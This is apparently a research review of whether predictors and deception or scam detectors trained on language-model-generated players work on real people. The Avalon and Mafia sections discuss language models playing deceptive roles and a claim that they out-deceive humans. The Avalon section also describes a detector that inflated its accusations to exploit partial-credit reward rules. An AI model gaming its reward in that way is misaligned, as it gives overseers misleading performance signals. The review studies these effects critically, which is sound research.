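A predictor trained on data from Qwen players matched the reference predictor trained on human data at about 256 players and was clearly ahead by 512, when its accuracy was 78.16%. With 4,096 players, its advantage was about 1.5 percentage points. Shapira and colleagues found the same pattern with three other kinds of predictor.

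The last row is a baseline that uses only the current review, not the agent's past behaviour. Qwen estimated each review's score, and a simulated traveller went to the hotel if the estimate was at least 8. This rule produced better training data than three of the five language models did by playing the game.

More data improved accuracy only when the generator was good enough. Predictors trained on Llama-3-8B's data were about 72% accurate with either 64 or 4,096 simulated players, and adding players didn't help with Llama-3-70B either. If a generator gets human behaviour systematically wrong, a predictor trained on more of its data learns the same mistakes more precisely.

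The choice of generator therefore matters more than the number of players, and the researchers learned which generator was best by testing on people. Someone with no human data would have had to guess. At 1,024 players, the five models' data gave an average accuracy of 75.8%, below both the sentiment baseline and the reference trained on 110 people. A rough comparison with human behaviour would not have identified the best generator either. Agents persuaded most of the language models about as often as they persuaded people. The only clear exception was Chat-Bison, which was much easier to manipulate, but its data was still better for training than Llama-3-8B's.

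Accuracy also varied with the agent. The predictor got about 86% of people's choices right when they faced the honest agent, but at most about 75% when the agent adapted to the traveller's last choice. Training on Qwen's data gave more accurate predictions than training on data from 32 people for every agent, and more accurate predictions than training on data from 110 people for most agents. Training on games with all six agents also predicted choices against a particular agent better than training only on games with that agent.

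### Calibration

Predictors trained only on generated players were less well calibrated than the one trained on people, whichever language model had produced the data. Suppose 70% of people go to the hotel in some situation, but 95% of generated players do. A predictor trained on people would give a 70% probability of going, and one trained on generated players would give 95%. Both would predict "go" and be right 70% of the time, so they would be equally accurate. But a booking site that used the second predictor to forecast demand would expect 950 bookings from 1,000 such customers and get about 700.

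Shapira and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the predictor was accurate but poorly calibrated. They argue that the large volume of generated data helps it learn general patterns, but that artificial regularities in the data make its confidence unreliable. Better generators improved both calibration and accuracy.

Mixing the two kinds of data solved much of the problem. A predictor trained on both the 110 people and Qwen players was better calibrated than one trained on the people alone, and its accuracy rose to 79.5%. That is only 0.4 percentage points higher than with Qwen players alone, so the human data improved calibration more than accuracy.

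### Using the same people twice

Human data can also improve the generator. Shapira and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, whose players had produced the worst training data, on the choices of the 110 people. An LSTM trained on the fine-tuned model's games then reached 80.1%, up from about 72%. That was higher than with any generator that hadn't been fine-tuned, including Qwen, which is nine times as large.

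The 80.1% result still depends on human data. The LSTM trained only on generated games, but the language model that generated them was fine-tuned on the choices of 110 people. When the LSTM trained directly on those people's choices, it reached 77.6%, so using the language model added about 2.5 points. This is probably because the fine-tuned model can play thousands of new games in roughly the same way as those people, including games with reviews that few of them saw, and because it could already interpret reviews well before fine-tuning.

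The researchers also used Llama-3-8B as the predictor, showing it a person's game so far and asking for the next choice. Without fine-tuning, it predicted 74.7% of choices correctly, compared with 72% for an LSTM trained on games Llama-3-8B had played. So the model's predictions reflected human behavior better than its own play did, much as Centaur predicts people's choices better than it generates them. Fine-tuning raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy to 79.6%.

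Finally, they trained the LSTM on the fine-tuned model's games plus the data from the original 110 people. They call this Double Use of human data for Augmented Learning, or DUAL. Accuracy stayed at 80.1%, but the expected calibration error fell from 0.15 to 0.08. This step requires only a little more training, because they already had the human data.

### Why the response to history matters

Two travellers can respond to reviews in the same way on average and still play differently. Suppose a person goes to the hotel 80% of the time after an honest round and 40% of the time after a deception, while a simulated traveller goes 60% of the time in both cases. If the two situations are equally common and the reviews are the same in both, each traveller goes 60% of the time overall. Their choices then look the same when grouped by type of review, but differ when grouped by whether the previous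 round was honest.

Shapira and colleagues made both comparisons. For history, they sorted decisions into 21 situations according to what the traveller had done in the last two rounds and whether it had been right. There is one situation for the first round, four for the second and sixteen for the later ones. For sentiment, they sorted decisions into five groups by the score of the review. In each case they listed how often people and generated players went to the hotel, and compared the two lists by cosine similarity,

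cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²),

which is 1 when the lists are proportional to each other. Small departures from 1 can matter a great deal. In the example above, the lists (0.8, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.95, although one traveller punishes deception and the other ignores it.

Generators that responded to history more like people do tended to produce better training data, while those that responded to sentiment more like people do tended to produce worse data. The researchers conclude that the game is mainly about strategy, and that it is misleading to treat it as a matter of judging whether a review sounds positive.

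The trend for sentiment is weak evidence by itself. The comparison has only seven points, and they aren't independent. Five are the original language models, one is the fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, and one is the sentiment baseline, which Qwen produced. Even with seven independent points, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level. The generators also hardly differed on sentiment, where all the similarities were above about 0.97. It's hard to see why a more human response to reviews would make training data worse, and chance or some other difference between the models may explain the trend.

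There is better evidence that history matters. Llama-3-8B's games were less useful for training when the researchers fine-tuned it to see only the last one or two rounds instead of the whole game. This experiment changes the memory and keeps the language model the same, although it covers only one model. The sentiment baseline also suggests that history matters. Accuracy was 79.08% with Qwen's players, which had access to the agent's past behavior toward them, and 76.59% with Qwen's estimates of the reviews alone.

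The honest agent is the exception. Against it, the sentiment baseline beat both Qwen's players and the human-trained reference. This is expected, because a traveller who trusts this agent only has to judge whether the review is good or bad.

### A second persuasion game

Shapira and colleagues repeated the test in GLEE, a collection of economic games in which two players communicate in ordinary language. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) describes the public data set as containing about 80,000 games between 13 language models, covering bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. In the persuasion games, a seller recommends a product and a buyer decides whether to buy it. The seller is a language model that writes its own messages, unlike the hotel agents. The same two players play 20 rounds, and the games differ in how likely the product is to be good,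 how much it is worth to the buyer and whether the seller knows that value.

The researchers trained predictors on up to 3,072 games between language models and tested them on 90 games with human buyers. For comparison, they also trained predictors on human games, repeatedly using 72 of the 90 for training and the other 18 for testing. There were 11.8 purchases for every refusal in the data, so they used AUROC instead of accuracy.

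Predictors trained on 1,024 generated games had a significantly higher AUROC than those trained on the 72 human games, as long as they could see at least the last four rounds. The researchers report no such advantage when the predictors could see only the last two. This held for TabSTAR, a neural network designed for tables that contain text, and for XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

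The result is encouraging because the sellers' messages are free text and the game has a different setting. But the human-trained reference was weak. If people refused as rarely as the overall ratio implies, its 72 training games would contain only about 110 refusals. All the AUROC values were also below about 0.75, so even the best predictor often ranked a refusal above a purchase. The human training games had one advantage, which was that they came from the same 18 versions of the game as the test games, while the generated games were spread over 90 versions.

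### Agents that the training data lack

In the main hotel experiment, the people in the test faced the same six agents as the players in the training data. In an earlier study, Shapira and colleagues set a harder test by training predictors on 210 people who had played against one set of six agents and testing them on 35 others who had played against a different set.

Predictors are slightly less accurate when the test uses agents absent from the training data. A predictor trained on data from 34 people who had met the test agents was 81.8% accurate, while one trained on data from 34 people who had met the other agents was 80.2% accurate. This difference of 1.6 points is about as large as the advantage of Qwen's data over human data in the later study.

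The simulated travellers in this earlier study followed simple rules instead of being played by language models. In each round, a traveller picks one of three rules at random: trust the agent if its recent reviews turned out to be accurate, go if the current review sounds good enough, or choose at random. To imitate learning, the traveller also has a small chance of simply making the right choice, which grows to about 4% after ten rounds with the study's settings. These players need so little computation that they could meet agents drawn from all 1,179 possible strategies, which would have been expensive with language models.

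Trained on these simulated travellers alone, the LSTM correctly predicted 78.6% of human choices. It did worse than when trained on 34 people who had met different agents from those in the test, and barely better than predicting the majority's choice after the same review, which was right 77.4% of the time. Its accuracy was 82.6% when trained on the 210 people, and 83.6% when trained on both those people and simulated travellers.

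The one-point gain came mostly from hard decisions. The researchers trained 15 copies of the LSTM on human data only, with different random starting weights, and called a decision hard if the copies disagreed about it, which happened for 15% of decisions. Adding simulated data raised accuracy on these from 53.7% to 60.8% without lowering it on the easy ones. However, because the hard decisions are those the LSTM was unsure about after training on human data, any useful change would look larger on them than on decisions in general.

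Simulated travellers helped the predictor only if they improved during the game. Random choices were also useful, even though they barely correlate with what people do. Without them, the simulation provided only 89% of its benefit. The full simulation was better for training than a simpler version in which travellers only judged reviews and learned, even though the simpler version resembled people more closely. This supports the idea that the personas in the later study may have helped by adding variety rather than realism.

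The input features include how long the player took to decide, which is always zero for simulated travellers. A predictor trained on both kinds of data could use this as a shortcut to distinguish simulated players from people. One trained only on simulated travellers cannot learn how human reaction times relate to choices, which may partly explain its poor result.

### Does generated data really beat human data?

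Shapira and colleagues conclude that a predictor trained without human choices can outperform one trained on them. Their results support this for the amounts of data they compared, but those amounts were very unequal.

| | Hotel game, familiar agents | Hotel game, new agents | GLEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated players | Language models | Rules of thumb | Language models |
| Human training data | 110 people, at most 13,200 decisions | 210 people, 71,579 decisions | 72 games, at most 1,440 decisions |
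| Trained on people | 77.6% | 82.6% | Lower AUROC |
| Trained on simulated players | 79.1% | 78.6% | Higher AUROC |
| Trained on both | 79.5% | 83.6% | |

In the main experiment, the best result used 4,096 Qwen players, 37 times the number of people. With nearly equal numbers, training on people worked slightly better, with about 77.6% for 110 people and 77.35% for 128 Qwen players. At that size, it took roughly two Qwen players to replace one person, which is surprisingly good given how little they cost. This rate would probably get worse with more people, because each doubling of the Qwen players added only about a third of a point.

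Training on human data gave more accurate predictions than training on simulated data only in the study that had a lot of human data. The studies differed in other ways too. The earlier one used simpler simulated players and tested predictions with agents missing from the training data, which nobody has done with language-model players. Accuracies in different columns of the table aren't comparable, because the later study used only the first two games against each agent.

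The researchers go further and say that someone who already has human data would gain more by adding language-model players than by recruiting more people. Their experiment can't show this, because it trained on at most 110 people and accuracy was still rising at that point. The earlier study made a similar comparison. Adding one simulated traveller for every person gave about 30% of the improvement that doubling the number of people would have given. Language-model players may do better than rules of thumb, and they are certainly cheaper than people, so they can be a better use of money even if they improve predictions less than the same number of people would.

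At least half of the people in the full hotel-game data set were students who played for course credit, and the data include only people who beat all six agents. Less persistent players might be harder to predict. The hotel game and GLEE's persuasion games also involve the same basic decision, whether to accept a recommendation from a better-informed partner. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet say when the method will fail.

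### Evidence from other studies

All the comparisons between generated and human training data in these persuasion games come from one research group. Work by others in 2025 and 2026 is only indirectly relevant.

*Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026) uses GLEE to study transfer from one population of agents to another. It trains predictors on about 197,000 decisions to accept or reject an offer, made by leading language models in a tournament, and tests them on 91 agents that teams built for a competition. These agents differ mainly in the software around the language model. This is a sensible way to study transfer when human data are scarce, but success on programs wouldn't show that the predictors work on people.

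*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) casts doubt on personas for imitating people. It compares persona prompts with prompts based on a cognitive model's equations, using records of 56,623 cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. With the stronger language models, the equation-based prompts matched the real verdicts about 4.7–9.1% more often. Bourgin and colleagues had also used a cognitive model, to generate training data for a neural network. A next step would be to generate hotel games with equation-based prompts and test whether they work better than the eight personas.

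The clearest failure is in a much simpler game, in which two players each ask for an amount of money between 11 and 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. According to Discover Magazine's *How AI Systems Fail the Human Test*, Yuan Gao and colleagues at Boston University had several versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Llama choose a number a thousand times each. No model's choices resembled those of people, who often pick 17, and the researchers advise extreme caution in using language models in place of human participants.

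That doesn't contradict the hotel results, because Gao and colleagues compared behaviour and didn't train a predictor. The hotel game is also probably easier for language models to simulate, because a traveller reads a review and remembers whether the agent lied, and the models have seen many examples of people reacting to reviews and to lies. The 11–20 game has no text to read and no history, so choices depend on how many steps ahead people reason, which language models often get wrong.

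## How well do deception detectors trained on generated games work on human games?

Training on generated games of Avalon made a small language model much better at finding the liars in other generated games. It helped much less on human games, and in one case it didn't improve the final verdict at all. But the human test had only 20 games, and they differed from the generated ones in other ways besides having human players.

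### Games that nobody played

In Avalon, most players are good and try to complete quests, while a hidden evil minority tries to make the quests fail. The evil players know each other, but each good player knows only their own side. In the version that Saad and colleagues used, three good and two evil players play up to five rounds, until one side has won three quests. One good player, the Investigator, has to name the two evil players.

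A script chose the teams, votes and quest results for the 250 games in advance, without people or programs playing them. Language models then wrote what the players said after each quest to fit those choices, so the discussion couldn't affect later teams or votes. GPT-5.2 wrote most of the dialogue, with one to three sentences per player in each round. In a human game, a persuasive liar may talk their way onto the next team, but a detector can't learn from these generated games how discussion influences play.

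Each message also followed one of 37 tactics, such as "evidence sharing", "misframing" or "gaslighting". Only 14% of the assigned tactics were open to both good and evil players, so a detector could usually identify a player's side from their tactic. This is another possible shortcut, because human players on the good side also dodge questions and mislead others.

GPT-5.4 wrote the training answers without knowing the players' roles. It wrote two for each round, and another language model chose the better one, using the true roles to break ties. By the end of a game, the chosen answers named the right pair 93% of the time. Picking two of the four candidates at random would be right 16.7% of the time, and guessing among the pairs that the quest results hadn't ruled out would be right about 32% of the time.

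### How the detectors learned

The detectors are versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, trained on 225 of the generated games and tested on the other 25. In each round, a detector receives the recent history, the latest discussion and its own earlier answers, then rates how suspicious each player is and predicts which players are evil. The "trace" detectors were trained only to produce these answers, while the "tactic" detectors were also trained to name each player's tactic.

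The detector first learned to imitate reference answers through supervised training. In reinforcement learning, it then wrote 16 answers to each prompt and received a score for each. The original scoring rules gave a lot of credit for complete and well-formed answers, and four of the five rules soon stopped distinguishing good answers from bad ones. The revised rules also scored whether the detector correctly identified each player's side and whether it rated the evil players as more suspicious than the good ones.

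The human test used 82 rounds from 20 text-chat games that Simon Stepputtis and colleagues had published in 2023. Each game had six players and included special roles. The detector took the place of an ordinary good player and had to choose a pair from the other five players, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time.

### Results on both kinds of games

In the table, "both named" is the share of games in which the final answer named both evil players and nobody else. The F1 score gives partial credit and here counts accused players instead of flagged matches. Results for trained trace detectors are averages of three runs, while those for each tactic detector come from a single run.

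| Detector | Both named, generated | F1, generated | Both named, human | F1, human | F1 over all rounds, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, untrained | 24% | .58 | 40% | .67 | .46 |
| Trace, original rules: supervised only | 36% | .70 | 47% | .71 | .58 |
| Trace, original rules: with reinforcement learning | 33% | .78 | 30% | .65 | .57 |
| Trace, revised rules: supervised only | 39% | .69 | 40% | .70 | .56 |
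| Trace, revised rules: with reinforcement learning | 64% | .86 | 40% | .72 | .60 |
| Tactic, untrained | 48% | .72 | 20% | .55 | .43 |
| Tactic, original rules: supervised only | 52% | .75 | 35% | .64 | .53 |
| Tactic, original rules: with reinforcement learning | 48% | .85 | 20% | .65 | .55 |
| Tactic, revised rules: supervised only | 48% | .74 | 45% | .66 | .54 |
| Tactic, revised rules: with reinforcement learning | 72% | .88 | 35% | .70 | .58 |
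| Accusing two players at random | 17% | .50 | 10% | .40 | .40 |
| Accusing everyone | 0% | .67 | 0% | .57 | .57 |

The tactic detector with the revised rules did best on generated games. It solved 72% of them and 35% of the human games, a transfer gap of 37 percentage points. The untrained model solved 48% of the generated games and 20% of the human games, so training still seems to have helped on human games, by 15 points compared with 24 on generated games.

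The failure to transfer is clearer for the trace detector with the revised rules. Training raised its success rate on generated games from 24% to 64%, but its success rate on human games stayed at 40%.

With only 20 human games, most of these differences could be due to chance. The tactic detector was right in 7 games (35%), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 57%. The untrained model was right in 4, with an interval of 8% to 42%, so we can't be sure that training helped. The tactic detector seems better than guessing, since picking pairs at random would be right in seven or more games only about once in 400 attempts.

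Results also vary when the same training is repeated. The two supervised-only tactic detectors were trained in the same way, because the scoring rules apply only to reinforcement learning, but one solved 35% of the human games and the other 45%.

Saad and colleagues didn't train a detector on human games, so it's unclear whether a success rate of 35% is poor or close to the best that a model of this size can do.

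The tactic detector was compared with larger models only on generated games. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 18 of the 25 games without special training, as many as the tactic detector, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 16. But in the fifth round, the tactic detector's F1 was .93, while the larger models scored between .55 and .70. On human games, the detector's fifth-round F1 was .64. It may have learned patterns in the generator's output that the larger models had never seen, but the fifth-round scores come from only ten generated games and six human ones.

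### Does the detector improve round by round?

Every trained detector had a higher F1 than the untrained model over all 82 human rounds. The revised trace detector's score rose from .46 to .60, the study's best evidence that training on generated games transfers to human ones.

However, F1 can rise just because a detector flags more players. The untrained model flagged 1.17 players per round, while the trained one flagged 2.13. A detector that flagged all five candidates in every round would score .57, higher than four of the eight trained detectors.

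Accusing more players explains only about a third of the improvement. If the untrained model had added random names until it accused as many players as the trained one, its F1 would have been about .51. The trained detector therefore probably chose its additional suspects better than at random.

Training raised F1 most in the early rounds, from .16 to .52 in the first and from .26 to .56 in the second. F1 fell slightly in the third round, from .61 to .58, and rose by less than .08 in the last two. On generated games, the untrained model flagged only 0.2 players on average in the first round, so much of the effect of training may have been to make it flag players sooner. That would be useful for warning a player during a game, but not for judging players at the end.

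Extra accusations may also explain why reinforcement learning with the original rules raised the trace detector's F1 from .70 to .78 on generated games but lowered it from .71 to .65 on human ones. One of the rules gave partial credit to answers with extra names, and on generated games the detector went from 1.5 accusations per round to 3.0. On human games, final answers with exactly two names fell from about 19 to 16, and correct answers fell from about 9 to 6. The extra names could therefore account for nearly all of the drop in correct answers, although some of the answers with extra names might have been wrong anyway.

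### The prompt mattered as much as the training

Saad and colleagues tested the detectors on human games with two prompts. The shorter one adapted the training prompt to six players and explained the additional rules. The longer one, which they used for the results above, also included the score, the rejected teams, the number of players to name, and advice on weighing evidence. It marked the Investigator's own messages as well. This was necessary because, with the shorter prompt, the trained detectors accused the Investigator, whose side they were supposed to be on, in 3 to 15 of the 82 rounds.

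| Human games solved, out of 20 | Shorter prompt | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, untrained | 1 | 8 |
| Trace, revised rules, with reinforcement learning (average) | 5 | 8 |
| Tactic, untrained | 5 | 4 |
| Tactic, revised rules, with reinforcement learning | 6 | 7 |

With the longer prompt, the untrained trace model solved eight games instead of one, a bigger improvement than any training produced. Training on generated games looks useful for the trace detector only with the shorter prompt. Instructions in a good prompt may be able to replace some of what the detector learned, such as naming exactly two players at the end.

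The harm from reinforcement learning with the original rules also depends on the prompt. With the shorter prompt, this training raised the trace detector's average F1 on human games from .57 to .62, although the detector solved fewer games outright.

### Why the human games were harder

The human games had more candidates to choose from, which explains some of the drop. How much depends on how one corrects for chance. The best tactic detector scored 72% on generated games, 4.3 times the chance level, and 35% on human games, 3.5 times the chance level, so by that measure it lost little. But on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is a perfect score, it fell from 66 to 28.

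The special roles in the human games included Merlin, who knows who is evil but has to hide his identity, Percival, a good player who tries to protect Merlin, and Morgana, an evil player who pretends to be Merlin. The generated games had none of these roles and no rejected teams, so the human test was the first time the detectors were run on games with either.

Saad and colleagues acknowledge that their generated dialogue may lack the hesitations, changes of subject and emotional cues of human deception. Human players could also send several messages in a round, whereas each generated player spoke once.

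Comparing the trained detectors with the untrained model shows roughly how much of the drop comes from training on generated games. The shorter prompt makes for a better comparison because it is closer to the one used for generated games. With that prompt, the two trained detectors in the table above scored 39 and 42 points lower on human games than on generated ones. The untrained model scored 19 points lower with the trace instructions and 23 points lower with the tactic instructions. About half the drop therefore also appears in a model that never trained on generated games, which suggests that the human games were harder for it. The other half is the part of the training gains that didn't carry over to human games. These figures come from a handful of games, so they could easily be off by ten points or more.

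None of this isolates the effect of human behaviour. That would require either people playing the five-player version without special roles or generated six-player games with those roles, and Saad and colleagues had neither.

One of the human records also contains an error. It shows a quest failing even though everyone on the team was good, which the rules don't allow. No detector solved that game, so leaving it out doesn't change how many games each one solved.

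### One detector on both kinds of Mafia games

A detector that hasn't trained on generated games can do at least as well on human games as on generated ones. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, asked GPT-4-Turbo to find the two mafia members in 28 human games of Mafia and in 35 games between GPT-4o players. The human players were paid participants in an earlier study. The detector read each game up to the end of the first day, then up to the end of the second, and so on, with the roles of eliminated players removed.

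| | Human games | Generated games |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 87 | 111 |
| At least one mafia member named | 58.62% | 52.27% |
| The same by guessing | 40.29% | 37.77% |
| Both named | 12.64% | 8.09% |
| The same by guessing | 2.64% | 2.20% |
| Messages per game | 72.50 | 268.63 |
| Words per message | 5.93 | 109.98 |

The difference between the detector's results on human and generated games is too small to support Kao and colleagues' conclusion that language models are better than people at deceiving others in conversation. Even if all the transcripts were independent, a gap this large between the rates for naming at least one mafia member would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The transcripts aren't independent, because the same game appears up to four times. On the fourth day, the detector instead did better on generated games, naming at least one mafia member in seven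 of nine, compared with five of eight human games.

The players may also have differed in ways unrelated to skill at lying. A generated game contained about 30,000 words of discussion, compared with about 430 in a human game. Kao and colleagues argue that the longer transcripts didn't hurt the detector's accuracy, because it became more accurate as it read more days. But this shows only that more evidence helps, and long messages could still make that evidence harder to find. The GPT-4o players may also be hard to tell apart because they all write alike.

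For training a detector, the difference in length is more worrying than the difference in accuracy. A detector trained to find liars from 110-word messages would have to recognise them from six-word messages, which leave little room for inconsistent stories or elaborate excuses.

### Have scam detectors passed the same test?

Researchers who study scams, a more practical use for deception detection, have the same problem with data because real scam calls are private and often part of criminal investigations. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026), a collection of generated phone scams in Chinese, builds on an earlier data set whose real recordings aren't public, and it leaves tests on real calls for future work. For *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026), a security company supplied 1,115 conversations generated from real fraud investigations because it couldn't share the originals. The detector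 was trained on 948 of these conversations and tested on the other 167.

Researchers have therefore tested most of these detectors only on generated conversations. In *Privacy Preserving Real-Time Scam Detection and Conversational Scambaiting*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of neural networks on four sets of generated dialogues. The networks' F1 scores on dialogues from the same sets were between .96 and 1.00. The researchers also had real exchanges with scammers, but they used them for another task, writing replies that waste a scammer's time. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) describes a detector that listens to the call instead of reading a transcript. In one of its two tests, the detector was trained on 1,280 generated conversations and tested on 320 from the same source.

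Such high scores may not hold even when only the scenario changes. In *TeleAntiFraud 2.0* (2026), a detector's F1 was .883 on generated calls from familiar scenarios. When the researchers left a whole family of scenarios out of the training data and tested on it, F1 fell to .605. The same generator produced all the calls, so differences between human and generated speech can't explain the drop. The researchers offer their calls as a diagnostic tool and don't claim that they match real ones.

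Generated conversations don't always have reliable labels either. A researcher who tells a simulated player to run a scam knows that the player is a scammer, but not whether the simulated victim will comply. Lochstampfor and Roy (2026) generated 3,201 scam conversations for *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* and trained classifiers to predict whether the victim complied, partly complied or refused. An audit found that half of the original labels were wrong. For example, the labelling program had counted "I don't have my credit card right now" as compliance. After corrections, the best classifier was 72.5% accurate on held-out generated conversations. Every conversation in the dataset was a scam, so the classifier couldn't have learned to tell scams from honest conversations.

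The same researchers then generated 10,985 conversations for *An Expanded Synthetic Conversation Dataset for Multi-Turn Smishing Detection* (2026). The best accuracy rose to 79.7%, and only 3.9% of the labels needed correcting. But they made the labels more consistent partly by instructing a victim called Carol always to refuse quickly and one called George always to see through the scam. If the victims mention their names, a classifier could learn to predict refusal from the name Carol, and testing it on held-out conversations with Carol wouldn't reveal the mistake. The generator also left faults such as repetition or one character speaking another's lines in 46.5% of the fake kidnapping calls, even after cleaning.

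Researchers wrote 35 scam calls by hand for *Detecting Voice Phishing with Precision* (2025) because they found the ones ChatGPT generated too crude and unrealistic.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) came closest to a test on real calls in *Combating Phone Scams with LLM-based Detection*. They used three public sets of generated dialogues and one set of transcripts of real scam calls from YouTube and similar sites. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were 99–100% accurate on all four sets using only the 50 most informative terms. The researchers don't make clear whether they tested a forest trained on generated calls on real ones, so this may not be a transfer result.

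The forests relied on keywords. Shen and colleagues had another language model write new scam and honest calls that all contained the 50 terms. On these calls, accuracy fell to 53%, and the forests detected only 16% of the scams. Unlike the shortcuts described earlier, keywords can work on real calls as well as generated ones, because real scammers also talk about gift cards and bank accounts. They stop working when scammers change their wording or honest callers discuss the same subjects.

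Shen and colleagues also tested five language models on the calls without training them first. The lowest recall was .72 on real calls and .86 on generated ones, so the real scams may have been harder to spot.

A related task, finding personal information such as names and addresses, has had a proper but very small test. In *DialogPII* (2026), models trained on generated dialogues did worse on ten real telephone calls than on generated dialogues. The researchers attribute the drop to hesitations and other features of spontaneous speech, and to postal codes and phone numbers in formats that the generated data lacked. Finding a phone number is much easier than finding a lie, so a scam detector's performance might drop more.

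Real scam conversations are now available for testing detectors trained on generated ones. Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, assembled 110 from public reports and forums, along with 18 generated scams and 150 harmless conversations. Their detector, a set of prompted language models that hadn't trained on generated scams, was 97.7% accurate on the real scams and harmless conversations. It also recognised all 83 romance frauds in another collection of real conversations, typically after six messages. The 97.7% figure may overstate the detector's accuracy, because 135 of the harmless conversations came from general dialogue collections and may look nothing like scams.

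A detector trained on generated games might do worse than a prompted model. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) tested prompted language models and fine-tuned models on real scams, and found that the prompted models generalised better to unfamiliar ones. A detector trained on generated scams would therefore have to beat both a good model with a good prompt and its own untrained version.

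## Can the loss of accuracy on people be estimated with few or no human labels?

Several methods estimate a classifier's accuracy on people from unlabelled human matches, but each relies on an assumption that researchers can check only with labels. A few hundred labels give a more trustworthy estimate, although an audit needs more when cheaters are rare or each player contributes many decisions. The score on people is harder to estimate than the score on simulated matches, which researchers can measure as precisely as they like.

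### Average confidence

Averaging a detector's confidence in its answers over unlabelled human matches gives an estimate of its accuracy on people. Confidence here is the probability the detector assigns to the answer it gives, so if it puts the probability of cheating at 10%, it is 90% confident that the player is not cheating. Researchers have used this method since at least 2019. It works if the detector is well calibrated on people.

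Neural networks are usually overconfident, so researchers often correct their confidence first. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a constant, which can be chosen so that average confidence equals accuracy on held-out simulated matches. Guillory and colleagues proposed another correction in 2021, the difference of confidences, which subtracts the drop in average confidence from the accuracy on simulated matches. If accuracy on simulated matches is 90%, and average confidence falls from 95% on those matches to 85% on human ones, the estimated accuracy on human matches is 80%. Both corrections use only simulated labels, so neither guarantees calibration on people.

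The collusion detector described earlier shows how wrong such an estimate can be. In the simulation, 94% of the players who spare an opponent collude, and 83% of those who don't are honest. A detector calibrated on the simulation therefore has 94% confidence when it flags a player and 83% when it doesn't.

| Human players | Average confidence | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour, 2% collude | 83.4% | 94.7% |
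| Human behaviour, half collude | 87.8% | 65.0% |
| Human behaviour, 2% collude | 86.1% | 69.8% |

The estimate depends only on how often people spare opponents, so it hardly changes. It is highest for the group on which the detector does worst.

### A confidence threshold

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed counting confident answers instead of averaging confidence. For a game, the procedure would be:

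1. Run the detector on labelled simulated matches that it hasn't trained on, and measure its accuracy, say 90%.
2. Find the confidence level that 90% of these matches exceed, say 0.7.
3. Run the detector on unlabelled human matches. The share with confidence above 0.7 is the estimated accuracy.

The detector doesn't have to be calibrated, but the threshold that fits simulated matches must also fit human ones. On natural variations of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. They were much worse when the test pictures showed subtypes missing from the training data, as when a classifier trained to recognise dogs is tested only on unfamiliar breeds. The average error was then 7–18 points, depending on the data set, compared with 22–30 for average confidence. Those tests are the better guide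 here, because people may play in ways that no simulated player did.

Garg and colleagues also proved that the method works in a simple case where the classifier relies on both a genuine clue and a shortcut, and only the shortcut becomes less reliable. When the two conflict, the classifier is less confident, so more cases fall below the threshold. But the estimate can be too high if the strongest genuine clues also disappear, for example because human cheaters are never as blatant as the most blatant simulated ones.

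### Agreement between models

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same kind of network twice on the same data, with different random seeds. The share of unlabelled test cases on which the two networks disagreed was close to their error rate.

The rate at which training runs disagree can estimate their error rate without labels if the runs are calibrated as a group. For example, suppose that 80% of all possible runs would classify a certain kind of match as cheating, and that 80% of such matches do involve cheating. A random run is then wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and two random runs disagree with the same probability. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) showed that this calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when the estimate matters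 most, and that checking it on new data requires labels.

Models can also share a mistake. Every copy of the collusion detector would learn the same rule from the simulation, so the copies would never disagree and the estimated error would be zero. Using different models doesn't necessarily solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, instead of the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes.

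*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that strong agreement is good evidence of correctness when errors are spread over many answers, but that no level of agreement guarantees correctness when all errors fall on the same wrong answer, as they must with two classes.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use agreement without assuming that it equals accuracy. Applied to games, it would work like this:

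1. Train at least three neural networks on simulated matches, or save several versions of one network during training.
2. For each pair, measure how often the two agree on held-out simulated matches and on unlabelled human matches.
3. Fit a straight line, Φ⁻¹(agreement on people) = a Φ⁻¹(agreement in simulation) + b, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.
4. If the pairs lie close to the line, apply the same a and b to accuracy.

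With a = 0.8 and b = −0.2, for example, a network that is 90% accurate in simulation would be about 80% accurate on people. On eight data sets where the line fitted well, the average error was between 0.5 and 3.9 points. On two where it fitted badly, the average errors were 6 and 8 points, so a bad fit is a useful sign that the estimate may be less accurate. The method works only for neural networks. For other classifiers, such as random forests, agreement and accuracy followed different lines.

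### How well the methods did in recent tests

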